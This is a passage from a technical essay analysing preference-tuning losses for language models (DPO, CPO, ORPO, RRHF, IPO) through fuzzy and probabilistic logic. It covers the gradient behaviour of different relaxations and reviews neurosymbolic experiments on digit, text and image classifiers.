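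Reichenbach's truth value, 1 − l + lw, equals the weighted model count of "if L then W", 1 − l(1 − w). The Reichenbach loss is therefore unCPO, the unconstrained loss that rewards making both answers improbable. The two expressions agree because product logic multiplies truth values as though the parts of a formula were independent, and under weighted model counting they are independent as long as no proposition occurs twice.

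When a proposition occurs twice, the Reichenbach value can differ from the count. The translation of ORPO first produces "if L and not W, then W and not L", which simplifies to "if L then W". Before simplification, the "if" part has the value 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 and the "then" part 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. Reichenbach gives 1 − 0.35 + 0.35 × 0.15 = 0.7025, while the count is still 0.65. The surplus of 0.0525 is the product of the two parts. It stands for the chance that both are true, which should be 0 because they contradict each other.

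### Rewriting the formula changes the loss

Under Goguen, the unsimplified ORPO formula has the truth value

min( 1, [w(1 − l)] / [l(1 − w)] ),

which is the ratio of the winner's odds to the loser's, capped at 1. The simplified formula gives w/l, capped at 1. Simplifying the logic before computing the loss thus turns a perceptron version of ORPO into RRHF. Both losses reach 0 at the same point, when w = l, but for the misordered pair the gradients are −1.43 and +2 for the unsimplified version and −1 and +1 for the simplified one.

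In the probabilistic reading, ORPO's odds come from the conditioning constraint that exactly one answer is valid, while in the fuzzy reading they come from redundant wording in the formula. A reader who has only the fuzzy loss can't tell whether that redundancy means anything.

The next table compares three logically equivalent formulas at w = 0.3 and l = 0.5. The last is the contrapositive, which reverses the conditional and negates both halves.

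| | If L then W | If L and not W, then W and not L | If not W then not L |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goguen | 0.6 | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| Reichenbach | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Gödel | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Kleene–Dienes | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Weighted model count | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The Gödel row matters most for preference tuning. "If the loser is valid, so is the winner" has the value w, so all of the gradient goes to the winner. "If the winner is not valid, neither is the loser" has the value 1 − l, so all of it goes to the loser. Few people would notice a difference between the two sentences, but the first gives a loss that trains the model to imitate good answers, and the second gives one that trains it to suppress bad ones. The first two columns agree for Gödel here but can differ at other values. At w = 0.8 and l = 0.9, the simplified formula has the value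 w and the unsimplified one has the value 1 − l, so the gradient again switches from winner to loser.

*Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen, 2022) shows that S-implications always give a conditional and its contrapositive the same truth value and the same gradients. R-implications generally don't, but the Łukasiewicz implication does because it is both an S-implication and an R-implication.

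*logLTN* (Badreddine, Serafini and Spranger, 2023) applies fuzzy logic to the logarithms of truth values, which prevents numerical trouble when many small numbers are multiplied. Negating a compound formula is awkward in logarithms, so the method first rewrites each formula to make "not" apply only to single propositions. It uses the product for "and" but the maximum for "or". Because these don't belong to the same t-norm, the rewriting can lower a formula's truth value but never raise it.

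In this system, the preference "not both L and not W" has the value 0.65. Rewriting it as "not L, or W" changes the value to max(0.5, 0.3) = 0.5 and replaces the Reichenbach implication with the Kleene–Dienes implication. Badreddine and colleagues point out that a solution that satisfies the rewritten formula satisfies the original at least as well. That is true of the values, but the gradient on this pair now goes entirely to the loser.

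They then replace the maximum with a smooth approximation, the logarithm of an average of exponentials, so that both sides of an "or" receive some gradient. At the mildest natural setting (their parameter α = 1), "not L, or W" has the value (1 − l + w)/2. Its gradients on the misordered pair are −0.375 and +0.625, the same as Łukasiewicz's, but they don't drop to zero when the winner overtakes the loser.

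### DPO's formula under the five relaxations

DPO's core formula involves four probabilities, two of them frozen. Suppose the reference model gives w₀ = 0.5 and l₀ = 0.2, and training has so far made things worse, so that w = 0.4 and l = 0.3. With β = 1, DPO itself has gradients of −0.65 and +0.65 on this pair. The fuzzy versions differ widely:

| Relaxation | Truth value of "if L and W₀, then W and L₀" | Gradient, log w | Gradient, log l |
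| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goguen | 0.53 | −1 | +1 |
| Reichenbach | 0.86 | −0.01 | +0.16 |
| Łukasiewicz | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gödel | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Kleene–Dienes | 0.7 | 0 | +0.43 |

Łukasiewicz logic gives no gradient here because the formula is fully true under it. "L and W₀" has the value max(0, l + w₀ − 1), which is 0 whenever l + w₀ ≤ 1, and the formula then holds vacuously. In this example the sum is 0.8. The loss would stay at zero even if the winner's probability fell to zero, as long as the loser's stayed at or below 0.5.

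Gödel logic has no gradient for a different reason. The formula is far from true, with a loss of 1.61, but "W and L₀" has the value min(0.4, 0.2) = 0.2. The whole gradient goes to the 0.2, which is the reference model's probability for the loser, and training can't change it.

Reichenbach has a gradient, but it pushes 11.5 times as hard on the losing answer as on the winning one. Only Goguen reproduces DPO's balance between the two answers. But all three R-implications, including Goguen, start with a loss of exactly 0, because the two halves of the formula have equal values while the model still equals its reference.

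### Operators that stop the gradient

These are instances of general problems that van Krieken and colleagues describe for fuzzy operators. They call a derivative vanishing if it is zero across a whole interval, where inputs produce no learning signal. They call an operator single-passing if at most one of its inputs has a nonzero derivative at a time. Combining single-passing operators always gives another single-passing operator, so training on a formula built entirely from minima and maxima adjusts at most one of its probabilities per step.

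The Łukasiewicz "and" has a derivative of zero on half of its domain. Van Krieken and colleagues show the effect with the formula "(a and b), or (not a and c)", following the gradient from random values of a, b and c. About 83.5% of starting points lead to a solution. The rest fail because both halves of the "or" are 0 when a + b ≤ 1 and c ≤ a, and no small change helps from there. This region fills one sixth of the cube of starting points, leaving 83.3%.

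Gödel logic always solves that formula, but it solves "(a or b) and (not a or c)" from only 88.8% of starting points. From a = 0.4, b = 0.2 and c = 0.1, for example, the gradient raises a until it passes 0.5, then lowers it again. The gradient never disappears, but a keeps moving back and forth around 0.5.

The same choice arises when combining examples across the whole dataset. Preference losses, like cross-entropy, join them with a product "and". Under a Gödel "and", only the worst pair would receive a gradient. Van Krieken and colleagues illustrate the danger with a raven painted red, and the equivalent in preference data would be a mislabelled pair. Under a Łukasiewicz "and" over n statements, only one in n! of the possible combinations of truth values has any gradient. That is 1 in 120 for five statements and about 1 in 3.6 million for ten. Even a Łukasiewicz preference loss, as computed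 here, therefore uses product logic to combine the pairs.

Some families of operators have a parameter that moves between these cases. The Yager S-implication with parameter p equals ((1 − l)^p + w^p)^(1/p), capped at 1. It is Łukasiewicz at p = 1 and approaches Kleene–Dienes as p grows. At p = 2, the gradients on the misordered pair are −0.26 and +0.74. The corresponding R-implication moves from Łukasiewicz to Gödel as p grows. For p above 1, its derivatives become infinite as l approaches w from above, and van Krieken and colleagues report that this makes training unstable.

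### Raising the consequent or lowering the antecedent

When a classifier reports a non-black raven, training can correct the violation of "ravens are black" by raising the score for the consequent, "black" (modus ponens), or by lowering the score for the antecedent, "raven" (modus tollens). Van Krieken and colleagues argue that the second correction is usually right, because non-black things that are not ravens far outnumber ravens. They criticise the Gödel R-implication because it can never make this correction, and the Łukasiewicz implication because it always changes both scores equally.

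Van Krieken's thesis, *Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning Systems* (2024), opens with a fable about the harm this preference can do. A network correctly recognises a white raven, but its supervisors, who know that ravens are black, tell it, "Thou are not a raven."

For preferences, raising the consequent means raising the winner's probability, and lowering the antecedent means lowering the loser's. The argument from base rates doesn't carry over, because it depends on most objects not being ravens, so that a high raven score is probably a mistake. A preference label records only that one answer is better than the other, which gives no reason to think that rejecting both is usually correct. Developers who have paid for good answers normally want the model to produce them more often. Lowering the antecedent makes sense for ravens but leads to vacuous satisfaction here, so a ranking of relaxations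 on classifiers need not hold for preference tuning.

Another of their observations does apply to preference tuning. A classifier that has seen a thousand black ravens and one non-black raven gets the same truth value for "all ravens are black" as one that has seen a thousand non-black non-ravens and one non-black raven. Yet the second has almost no evidence about ravens. Likewise, the bare formula "if L then W" is fully true for a model that accepts every winner and for a model that rejects every answer.

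The Reichenbach implication has a related difficulty, which van Krieken and colleagues call a corner problem. Most objects are neither ravens nor black, so both scores are usually near 0. The rule is already true there, but the derivative with respect to the raven score still has its full size of 1, so most of the gradient lowers scores that are already low. Their remedy, the sigmoidal implication, passes the truth value through an S-shaped curve that is flat near 0 and 1. With the steepness used in their plots (s = 9), the derivative at this corner drops to about a tenth of its former size. This weakens the pull towards the corner but doesn't make the corner a worse solution.

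These derivatives are taken with respect to the truth values. Van Krieken and colleagues conclude that Goguen will not work well for learning because its derivatives explode at small values. For example, if "raven" scores 0.1 and "black" scores 0, the derivative for "black" is 10. But for a language model's preference loss measured in log probabilities, Goguen's gradients are exactly −1 and +1 on every misordered pair, so they do not explode.

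The choice of coordinates can determine whether a solution is vacuous. In one of their examples with Reichenbach, "raven" starts at 0.6 and "black" at 0.5, and following the gradient moves them to about 0.3 and 1. If tiny gradient steps adjust the two scores directly and independently, they keep l² − (1 − w)² constant, where l is the antecedent's score and w is the consequent's. Our misordered pair, with w = 0.3 and l = 0.5, then ends with the loser at 0 and the winner at only 0.51. If the steps adjust log w and log l instead, the pair ends with the winner at 1 and the loser at 0.16. Training a language model adjusts neither the scores nor their logs directly, because it changes parameters that affect both probabilities. The formula and its relaxation determine the initial gradient on each answer, but not where training ends.

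### Formal comparisons from 2024 to 2026

Later work has tried to prove which logics suit gradient descent. In *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (2026), Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues extend a 2024 conference paper in which they encoded several logics in Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs. They cover the Gödel, Łukasiewicz, Yager and product logics and two designed for machine learning, DL2 and STL. In the process, they found mistakes in earlier pen-and-paper proofs, including some of their own.

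Their main criterion for learning is shadow-lifting. A fuzzy "and" has this property if raising one of its parts raises the value of the whole when the other parts share the same nonzero value. Product logic has this property, but Gödel, Łukasiewicz and Yager logics don't. In Gödel logic, this is because the minimum ignores every part except the lowest. Varnai and Dimarogonas introduced the property in 2020 and proved that no "and" can be shadow-lifting, associative and idempotent (so that "x and x" equals x). Product logic gives up idempotence for better gradients, so its value depends partly on how a formula is worded.

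No logic in the comparison has every property Affeldt and colleagues want. They single out product logic and DL2, which "bear promise" because both combine shadow-lifting with a well-behaved algebra and a sound proof system.

For the preference formula, Goguen's logic and DL2 lead to the same loss. DL2 measures truth on a scale from minus infinity up to 0, where 0 means true. In the version that Affeldt and colleagues formalise, "and" is addition, and "if a then c" has the value −max(0, a − c). If we use log l and log w as the truth values, "if L then W" becomes −max(0, log l − log w), which is RRHF with its sign reversed. The losses match because taking logarithms turns the products and quotients of Goguen's logic into the sums and differences of DL2.

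*Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* (2026) likewise identifies product as the only shadow-lifting logic among the fuzzy ones it considers. It notes that the gradients of its fuzzy conditionals vanish whenever the antecedent is no truer than the consequent. It also reports that fuzzy logics trained worse than shadow-lifting ones, although the choice of number range may have contributed.

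Both comparisons define shadow-lifting for "and", and Affeldt and colleagues leave its extension to other connectives for future work. The core formula of CPO, ORPO and RRHF contains a conditional but no "and", so shadow-lifting can't distinguish between product logic's two conditionals, Goguen and Reichenbach. Goguen gives RRHF, which neither rewards nor penalizes a joint fall in the two probabilities, while Reichenbach gives unCPO, which rewards one.

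## What the logical reading leaves undetermined

A truth table shows which combinations of valid and invalid answers count for or against a preference loss. Training also depends on factors the table leaves out, including the penalty function, the probability model behind the weights, the length of the answers, and the parameters shared between answers. Each is a reason to doubt that the recovered formula explains the loss, and some of these doubts can be answered better than others.

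### One formula, two penalties

DPO and IPO have the same formula and differ only in the outer function f. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, argue that this difference can determine whether the reference model restrains training at all.

Suppose everyone prefers one answer to another. The Bradley–Terry model gives that preference a probability of 1 only if the difference between the two answers' rewards is infinite. DPO's optimal model depends on that difference divided by β, which is still infinite, so the rejected answer's probability goes to zero for every β, including large values meant to keep the model near its reference.

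The judgements in a dataset can be unanimous even when people disagree. If 80% of people prefer the winner and the dataset contains three judgements of the pair, all three favour the winner with probability 0.51. With one judgement per pair, the data are always unanimous. Reinforcement learning from human feedback has the same problem in theory, but Gheshlaghi Azar et al. suggest that the problem is less severe in practice because the separate reward model underfits and never reaches infinite rewards.

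IPO maximises the probability that people prefer the model's answer, whereas DPO in effect maximises the log odds, with the same penalty for leaving the reference model. A probability can't exceed 1, so the penalty in IPO never becomes negligible. The resulting loss pulls ρ towards 1/(2β). With two answers, a uniform reference model and a unanimous preference, IPO's optimum gives the winner a probability of 0.51 at β = 10, 0.62 at β = 1 and 0.993 at β = 0.1. DPO's optimum gives it 1 in all three cases. In experiments on toy models with three possible answers, one of which had beaten both others, DPO converged on always producing that answer at every β tested, while IPO stayed close to the reference model when β was large.

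The penalty f determines how hard the loss pushes and when it stops or reverses, but it can't change how the push is divided between the preferred and rejected answers. When ρ is DPO's difference of log ratios, the gradients on log w and log l are equal and opposite for any f, as the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) sets out. Changing the formula, as in the step from CPO to unCPO, can change that division.

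IPO also has the weakness that comes from the common ratio. In an appendix, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues consider three equally likely answers, of which the data compare only two. At β = 0.5 with a unanimous preference, IPO's loss is lowest when the winner is about 2.7 times as probable as the loser. Probabilities of 0.60 for the winner, 0.22 for the loser and 0.18 for the third answer meet this condition, but so do 0.06, 0.022 and 0.918. In the second case, the winner has fallen from 0.33 to 0.06, and most of the probability has moved to the answer nobody judged. Likelihood displacement is therefore possible at an exact minimum of IPO's loss.

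Evidence also suggests that f matters less in practice than in the limit. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) treats DPO, SLiC and IPO as the same binary classifier trained with the standard logistic, hinge and squared losses, respectively. Near the reference model, any smooth f behaves like the squared loss with effective strength |f″(0)/f′(0)| × β. The ratio is 1 for IPO and 1/2 for DPO in the paper's parameterisation, so DPO needs about twice the β for the same restraint.

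They then compared six choices of f on a summarisation task, with an 11-billion-parameter preference model as the judge. Under every loss, quality followed a similar pattern, rising and then falling as the model moved further from the reference model. The squared losses did best at a β of about 1 and most of the others at about 10. Choosing β appeared to matter more than choosing f. These results support the reply for summary quality, but the comparison did not track the winner's probability.

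### Whether both answers can be true

The "both valid" row of the truth table is impossible for a single draw from the model, and CPO turns out not to need it. At β = 1,

−log σ(log w − log l) = −log( 1/(1 + l/w) ) = −log( w/(w + l) ).

If we draw one answer from the model, it is the winner with probability w and the loser with probability l. These events are mutually exclusive, so the answer is one of the two with probability w + l. The fraction w/(w + l) is therefore the probability that the model produced the winner, given that it produced one of the two. It is also the Bradley–Terry probability of the winner when the model's probabilities serve as the strengths of the two answers. This reading requires no additive constraint and involves no double counting.

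Richardson and colleagues can fall back on their threshold reading of "valid", which lets both answers be valid at once. This makes sense of the row but not its weight, because once the model and the threshold are fixed, an answer either passes or fails, and there is no reason to say that it passes with probability w.

A random threshold would supply one. If the threshold is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, an answer with probability w passes with probability w. But two answers judged against the same threshold are not independent, because the more probable one passes whenever the other does. The next table shows the results of CPO's core formula, "if the loser is valid, so is the winner", under three assumptions, given that at least one answer is valid. As before, w = 0.3 and l = 0.5.

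| Assumption | Both valid | At least one valid | Probability of the formula | Resulting loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One draw from the model | 0 | 0.8 | w/(w + l) = 0.375 | CPO |
| A separate threshold for each answer | 0.15 | 0.65 | w/(w + l − wl) = 0.46 | cCPO |
| One shared threshold | 0.3 | 0.5 | min(1, w/l) = 0.6 | RRHF, before length normalisation |

An assumption about dependence can thus account for the entire difference between CPO and RRHF, which looked like a difference between probabilistic and fuzzy logic. Without the condition that at least one answer is valid, the shared threshold gives min(1, 1 − l + w), the Łukasiewicz conditional. The translation assumes independence, which leads to cCPO, and Richardson and colleagues need the additive constraint to get from cCPO to CPO.

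ORPO is one point in favour of treating the two answers as independent. If the answers exclude each other, "exactly one is valid" and "at least one is valid" describe the same outcomes, so ORPO's formula gives CPO's loss. The two formulas give different losses only if both answers can be valid.

Both probabilistic readings also depend on β = 1. For other values, the CPO loss is

−log( w^β / (w^β + l^β) ).

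Raising the probabilities 0.3 and 0.5 to the power β = 0.1 gives 0.89 and 0.93, which changes the sigmoid's value from 0.375 to 0.487. The new value is no longer a ratio of counts made from the original probabilities, but one can still read it as a draw from a flattened model, which gives every whole answer a probability proportional to its original probability raised to the power β. The Bradley–Terry reading also still holds, since strengths can be any positive numbers. Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that the ordinary and conditional semantic losses are special cases at β = 1, the value they used in their training runs.

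One can defend the logic by treating β as part of the penalty. A positive β never changes which of two ratios is larger, so the losses keep their order from strict to weak. This defence gives up only the interpretation of the sigmoid's value as the probability of a formula.

### Long answers and the meaning of "not"

With raw probabilities, long answers make the unconstrained formula "if L then W" vacuously true from the start. For example, w = e^(−60) and l = e^(−55) are ordinary values for answers of fifty or sixty tokens. The formula's semantic loss is about 1.3 × 10⁻²⁴ for this pair, although the model gives the loser 148 times the winner's probability. Standard 64-bit arithmetic keeps about sixteen digits and would round the count to exactly 1. CPO's loss on the same pair is log(1 + e⁵) ≈ 5.01.

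The problem affects the whole grid of sixteen losses between the unlikelihood baseline and unCPO. At this scale the "both valid" row has a weight of e^(−115), so it makes no practical difference where a loss puts it. The sixteen losses collapse into four groups according to their treatment of "neither valid":

| "Neither valid" counts on | Examples | Loss | Gradient, log w | Gradient, log l |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
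| the bottom | cross-entropy, with or without unlikelihood | 60 | −1 | about 0 |
| neither side | CPO, ORPO | 5.01 | −0.99 | +0.99 |
| both sides | qfUNL, bCE | 0.69 | about 0 | about 0 |
| the top | unCPO, cfUNL | about 10⁻²⁴ | about 0 | about 0 |

Half of the losses give no usable gradient, the unlikelihood term in the baseline has no effect, and CPO and ORPO are indistinguishable despite their different constraints.

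Length normalisation restores the differences. Suppose the winner has 60 tokens and the loser 50. Their normalised scores are e^(−1) ≈ 0.37 and e^(−1.1) ≈ 0.33, and the losses become 0.24 for unCPO, 0.64 for CPO and 0.62 for ORPO. Normalisation also ranks the winner above the loser, even though the loser has the higher raw probability.

Normalisation also changes what "not" means. With raw probabilities, 1 − w is the probability that the model produces anything other than this exact text. It is close to 1 for every long answer, good or bad, so "the winner is not valid" carries almost no information. With normalised scores, 1 − 0.37 = 0.63 measures how far the answer's typical token falls short of certainty, and it isn't the probability of any event. Negating first and normalising afterwards gives (1 − e^(−60))^(1/60), which is still practically 1. The translation rules turn "1 − P" into "not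 P" with either order and give no reason to prefer one.

Length-normalised scores are arguably the better weights for "valid", because an answer shouldn't become less valid just by being longer. According to Richardson and colleagues, the original ORPO and SimPO used length normalisation, while the original DPO and CPO did not. Whether scores are normalised matters most for ORPO, because its odds contain the negations 1 − w and 1 − l, while CPO and DPO reduce to ratios without negation. A prediction about ORPO or unCPO therefore has to specify the weights as well as the formula.

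### More than one formula for the same loss

Richardson and colleagues use the term "compositionality" for the rule that each probability gets one proposition. They acknowledge that without this rule, extra variables and other weights can encode any of the losses. The single proposition that reproduces CPO doesn't need the combined weight w/(w + l). *Numerical Considerations in Weighted Model Counting* (2025) explains that general weighted model counting gives a proposition and its negation separate weights, which need not add up to 1. The weights can therefore be w and l themselves. Richardson and colleagues are right about this encoding when they object that such encodings hide the meaning in the weights.

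The objection is weaker against an encoding that uses a coin toss. A fair coin picks one of the two answers, and the picked answer is then checked for validity. It is the winner and valid with probability w/2, and the loser and valid with probability l/2. Given that the picked answer is valid, it is the winner with probability w/(w + l), which is CPO again. Each proposition has a plain meaning and keeps its ordinary weight, and the additive constraint disappears. The core formula is now "the coin picked the winner", which contains no conditional and so cannot be satisfied vacuously.

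The core formula isn't unique even when compositionality holds. ORPO counts only the rows where exactly one answer is valid. Its core formula must be true when that answer is the winner and false when it is the loser, but the other two rows are free, meaning the formula can take either value there. Four formulas qualify: "if L then W", "W", "not L" and "W and not L". The same four work for CPO, which leaves out "neither valid" and counts "both valid" on both sides whatever the formula's value. For DPO, ten of the sixteen rows are free, so 2¹⁰ = 1,024 core formulas are possible. The construction always picks the weakest one, because its conditional is true in every free row.

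The vacuous solutions of CPO's core formula therefore come from how the formula is constructed, not from the loss. unCPO has no free rows, so only one formula fits it, and its vacuous solutions do come from the loss.

For each of CPO, ORPO and DPO, the algebra still allows only one pair of formulas over the given propositions in the numerator and denominator of the ratio. The conclusion that CPO neither rewards nor penalises a joint fall in both probabilities still holds, because it depends only on this pair. It is much less informative that CPO and ORPO share the core "if L then W", because they also share the core "W".

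### The statistical account

Tang and colleagues keep the ratio inside the loss fixed and vary the penalty, the reverse of the logical reading. Their approach treats preference tuning as a statistical problem in which the model predicts which of two answers people will choose. This view explains some failures that have no counterpart in the truth table.

*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li et al., 2026) studies what happens when no set of Bradley–Terry scores fits the preferences. Suppose 75% of people prefer A to B and 75% prefer B to C. Each preference has odds of 3 to 1. Bradley–Terry scores require these odds to multiply to 9 to 1, so 90% should prefer A to C. If only 75% do, no scores fit, even though the ranking is consistent. Wills and colleagues prove that a larger model can't remove the resulting error.

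The logical and statistical accounts differ more clearly when preferences form a cycle. If the data rank A above B, B above C and C above A, the three core formulas are "if B then A", "if C then B" and "if A then C". All three are true when every answer is valid, and also when none is, so the core formulas alone suggest that the data can be satisfied. But the statistical account correctly implies that the loss can't be brought near zero. The three log ratios in CPO or DPO must sum to zero, so the average loss can't fall below log 2 ≈ 0.69.

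Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) find in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that DPO can fail even when the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly. The derivation of DPO assumes that the language model can express every possible distribution over answers, but real language models can't adjust each output probability independently of the others, as Gopalan (2025) points out in the talk *Your DPO Algorithm is Secretly a Misspecified Reward Estimator*. If the true rewards lie outside what the model can express, DPO fits the closest expressible rewards, and which rewards are closest depends on how often each pair appears in the data.

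Their example has three answers, A, B and C, with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The model has one parameter θ and gives the answers probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, so raising A's probability always lowers B's. It starts at θ = 0, with an average reward of 2. If nearly all comparisons are between A and C, DPO with β = 1 moves θ to about 1, which fits those comparisons perfectly. But the probability of B, the best answer, falls from 33% to 9%, and the average reward drops to 1.85. If nearly all comparisons are between A and B, θ moves to about −0.5 instead, B's probability rises to 51%, and the average reward rises to 2.20. Both results assume unlimited, correctly labelled data and exact minimisation of the loss.

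The logical reading cannot distinguish these datasets. It translates each pair separately, so the formula for A and C doesn't include B. It also doesn't represent frequency, since stating a preference a thousand times is logically equivalent to stating it once but adds a thousand terms to the loss.

Gopalan and colleagues tested their diagnosis with AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable number to the implicit reward of each training answer. A penalty keeps these numbers from changing the solution that reinforcement learning would reach, to a first approximation. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions from many disciplines. Accuracy was 25.4% before tuning, 27.1% with DPO, 31.7% with IPO, 32.6% with DPOP and 39.3% with AuxDPO. AuxDPO's gain fits their explanation but doesn't establish it, because the extra numbers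 also let the loss fit an awkward or mislabelled pair without changing the model.

The statistical account is no more specific about likelihood displacement than the logical one. Both allow the winner's probability to fall, so, as Wills and colleagues note, predicting people's choices well doesn't guarantee better generated text.

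## Controlled comparisons on image and text classifiers

We can calculate which answer a loss pushes and how hard, but we have to train a network to find out what it learns. Neurosymbolic researchers have done this many times with small classifiers, where they can keep the data, the network and the rule fixed and change only the relaxation.

### Learning arithmetic from a rule

Medina Grespan, Gupta and Srikumar (2021), in *Evaluating Relaxations of Logic for Neural Networks*, compared four relaxations on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. One network learned to read single digits from 1,000, 5,000 or 25,000 labelled images. Two "operator" networks took pairs of images and predicted the last digit of the sum and of the product, respectively. They learned only from 5,000 unlabelled pairs and rules such as "if the first image is a 7 and the second is a 5, then the sum is 2".

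A single logic expressed the whole problem as one long "and", which joined the rules to the labelled data, written as statements like "this image is a 7". Goguen and Reichenbach, which the paper calls R-Product and S-Product, handle "and", "or" and "not" identically, so they differ only in the conditional.

Before training anything, Medina Grespan and colleagues scored how well each logic preserves tautologies. The score is a formula's average truth value when its propositions range evenly over all values between 0 and 1, so a perfect logic would always score 1. "If A then A" scores 1 under Goguen. Under Reichenbach its value is 1 − a + a², where a is the truth value of A, and this averages 5/6. Łukasiewicz did best overall, Goguen came next, and Kleene–Dienes (which they call S-Gödel) mostly scored about 0.75. But Goguen scored only 0.50 on "A is equivalent to A and A", the lowest of the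 four logics.

Łukasiewicz logic did not perform best, even though it is the most faithful to classical logic of those compared, which suggests that fidelity is not what matters for training. The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, of the two operator networks.

| Conditional | 1,000 labels | 5,000 labels | 25,000 labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goguen | 88.0 | 90.8 | 91.8 |
| Kleene–Dienes | 87.3 | 91.1 | 91.5 |
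| Reichenbach | 76.9 | 88.6 | 90.1 |
| Łukasiewicz | 75.9 | 84.5 | 82.3 |

The cleanest comparison is between Goguen and Reichenbach, which differ only in the conditional. With 1,000 labels, their operator accuracy differed by 11 points, while their digit accuracy was similar, at 96.3% and 95.1%. With more labels, the gap in operator accuracy shrank to about 2 points.

The gradients may explain this result. An untrained sum network gives each of its ten answers a probability of about 0.1. At that probability, the Reichenbach loss has a gradient nine times as large with respect to the log of the premise as to the log of the conclusion, while Goguen's two gradients are equal in size. The premise comes from the digit network, which has its own labels, so most of the Reichenbach gradient probably worked against those labels and did little to train the sum network.

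A two-stage version supports this explanation. Medina Grespan and colleagues trained the digit network alone, used its predictions to label the unlabelled pairs, and then trained the operators on those labels. This removes the conditional, so Goguen and Reichenbach give the same loss. With 5,000 labels, the operators reached 92.2%, higher than with either conditional.

The other two rows of the table are harder to interpret. Kleene–Dienes was unstable and needed a few epochs of Goguen training first. Even then, the digit network began giving low scores to every digit, which makes the premises false and the rules vacuously true. The experimenters stopped this by freezing the digit network, so the 87.3% comes from a run in which training could not change the premises' truth values. The Łukasiewicz "and" gave almost no gradient over so many statements, so they replaced it with a plain sum. Where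 results with little data varied a lot between random seeds, they ran extra seeds and averaged the best three.

Goguen's lead over Kleene–Dienes also depends on the amount of unlabelled data. With 1,000 labels and 1,000 unlabelled pairs instead of 5,000, Kleene–Dienes reached 62.7%, Goguen 53.3% and Reichenbach 49.6%.

The text task in the same paper is chunking, in which a network marks where noun phrases, verb phrases and so on begin and continue. The rules forbid impossible sequences, such as a word that begins a noun phrase followed by one that continues a verb phrase. With a tenth of the training data and no rules, the F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) was 79.5 for both product logics, 76.5 for Łukasiewicz and 70.3 for Kleene–Dienes. Adding the rules raised the score to 80.1 for Goguen and 79.7 for Reichenbach. Most of the difference between logics here comes from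 how they join labelled examples, since it appears before the rules add any conditionals. Preference losses all join their pairs with a product "and", so that part of the result doesn't distinguish between them.

### The ranking reverses on another digit task

Van Krieken and colleagues also used MNIST and found the opposite order. They labelled 1% of the images and added rules about whether two images show the same digit, such as "if x is a 3 and y is a 3, then x and y are the same" and "if x is a 3 and x and y are the same, then y is a 3". Without rules, the digit classifier reached 95.2% accuracy. The next table shows the results of changing only the conditional. The middle column gives the share of the gradient that went to conclusions rather than premises, and the last column gives the share of that conclusion gradient that raised a true conclusion. Random gradients would score about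 10% in the last column.

| Conditional | Accuracy (%) | Gradient on conclusions (%) | Of which correct (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reichenbach | 96.3 | 9 | 73 |
| Łukasiewicz | 96.0 | 50 | 7 |
| Kleene–Dienes | 95.7 | 8 | 82 |
| Goguen | 93.6 | 99 | 0 |
| Gödel | 90.5 | 100 | 5 |

Goguen and Gödel did worse than using no rules at all. They put nearly all their gradient into raising conclusions, and nearly all of those conclusions were false. Łukasiewicz raised false conclusions almost as consistently, but it also lowered premises, and it beat the baseline. Van Krieken and colleagues conclude that the push on the premise is necessary. (They measure gradients with respect to truth values. In log probabilities, Goguen's two pushes are equal.)

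Goguen beats Reichenbach by 11 points on one task and loses to it by almost 3 on another. I think the most likely explanation is that the tasks differ in which half of the rule tends to be wrong.

In the arithmetic task, the operator networks had no labels, so a violated rule usually meant a wrong conclusion. In the same-digit task, labelled examples had already trained the model on both the premise and the conclusion, and both are usually false for two random images, so a violated rule mostly meant that the model had wrongly accepted the premise. A preference label doesn't show which kind of error occurred, since it doesn't specify whether the model should accept the winner or reject the loser.

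Other choices in the same study mattered as much as the conditional. Replacing the Adam optimiser with plain gradient descent raised accuracy with the sigmoidal implication from 96.3% to 97.3%. On a related set of rules about digits that sum to 9, using product logic only for "and" and "or", with the other operators fixed, lowered accuracy to 20.3%, but using it for every operator gave 96.1%. An operator's score therefore applies only to the combination of operators it was tested in.

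### DL2 and the weight on the rule

DL2 ("Deep Learning with Differentiable Logics") is a system that Fischer and colleagues built in 2019 specifically for neural networks. It gives each statement a penalty for being false, which is 0 if the statement is true and has no upper limit. The penalty for "x ≤ y" is max(x − y, 0). "And" adds penalties, and "or" multiplies them. DL2 has no separate conditional, so "if P then Q" becomes "not P, or Q", and its penalty is the product of the penalties for "not P" and Q. The later version that Affeldt and colleagues formalise has a different conditional, which gives RRHF. In the original, training pushes Q towards being true in proportion to the penalty for "not P", so the push weakens as training makes P false.

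Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2023), in *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems*, tested DL2 against fuzzy conditionals on two image datasets, Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles). They used only part of each dataset and made 10% of the labels wrong, to leave room for the rules to help. The rules described similarities between classes. One example is "if the image may be a car, then a truck is at least as likely as a dog", where "may be" means a probability of at least 10%. Each cell gives classification accuracy, then the percentage of cases in which the rule held, then λ, the weight on the logical loss relative to the ordinary cross-entropy.

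| Training | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No rules | 77.6 / 84.3 / – | 79.1 / 48.7 / – |
| DL2 | 77.9 / 89.2 / 0.6 | 78.6 / 52.2 / 0.4 |
| Reichenbach | 76.8 / 92.6 / 0.8 | 79.1 / 80.5 / 0.8 |
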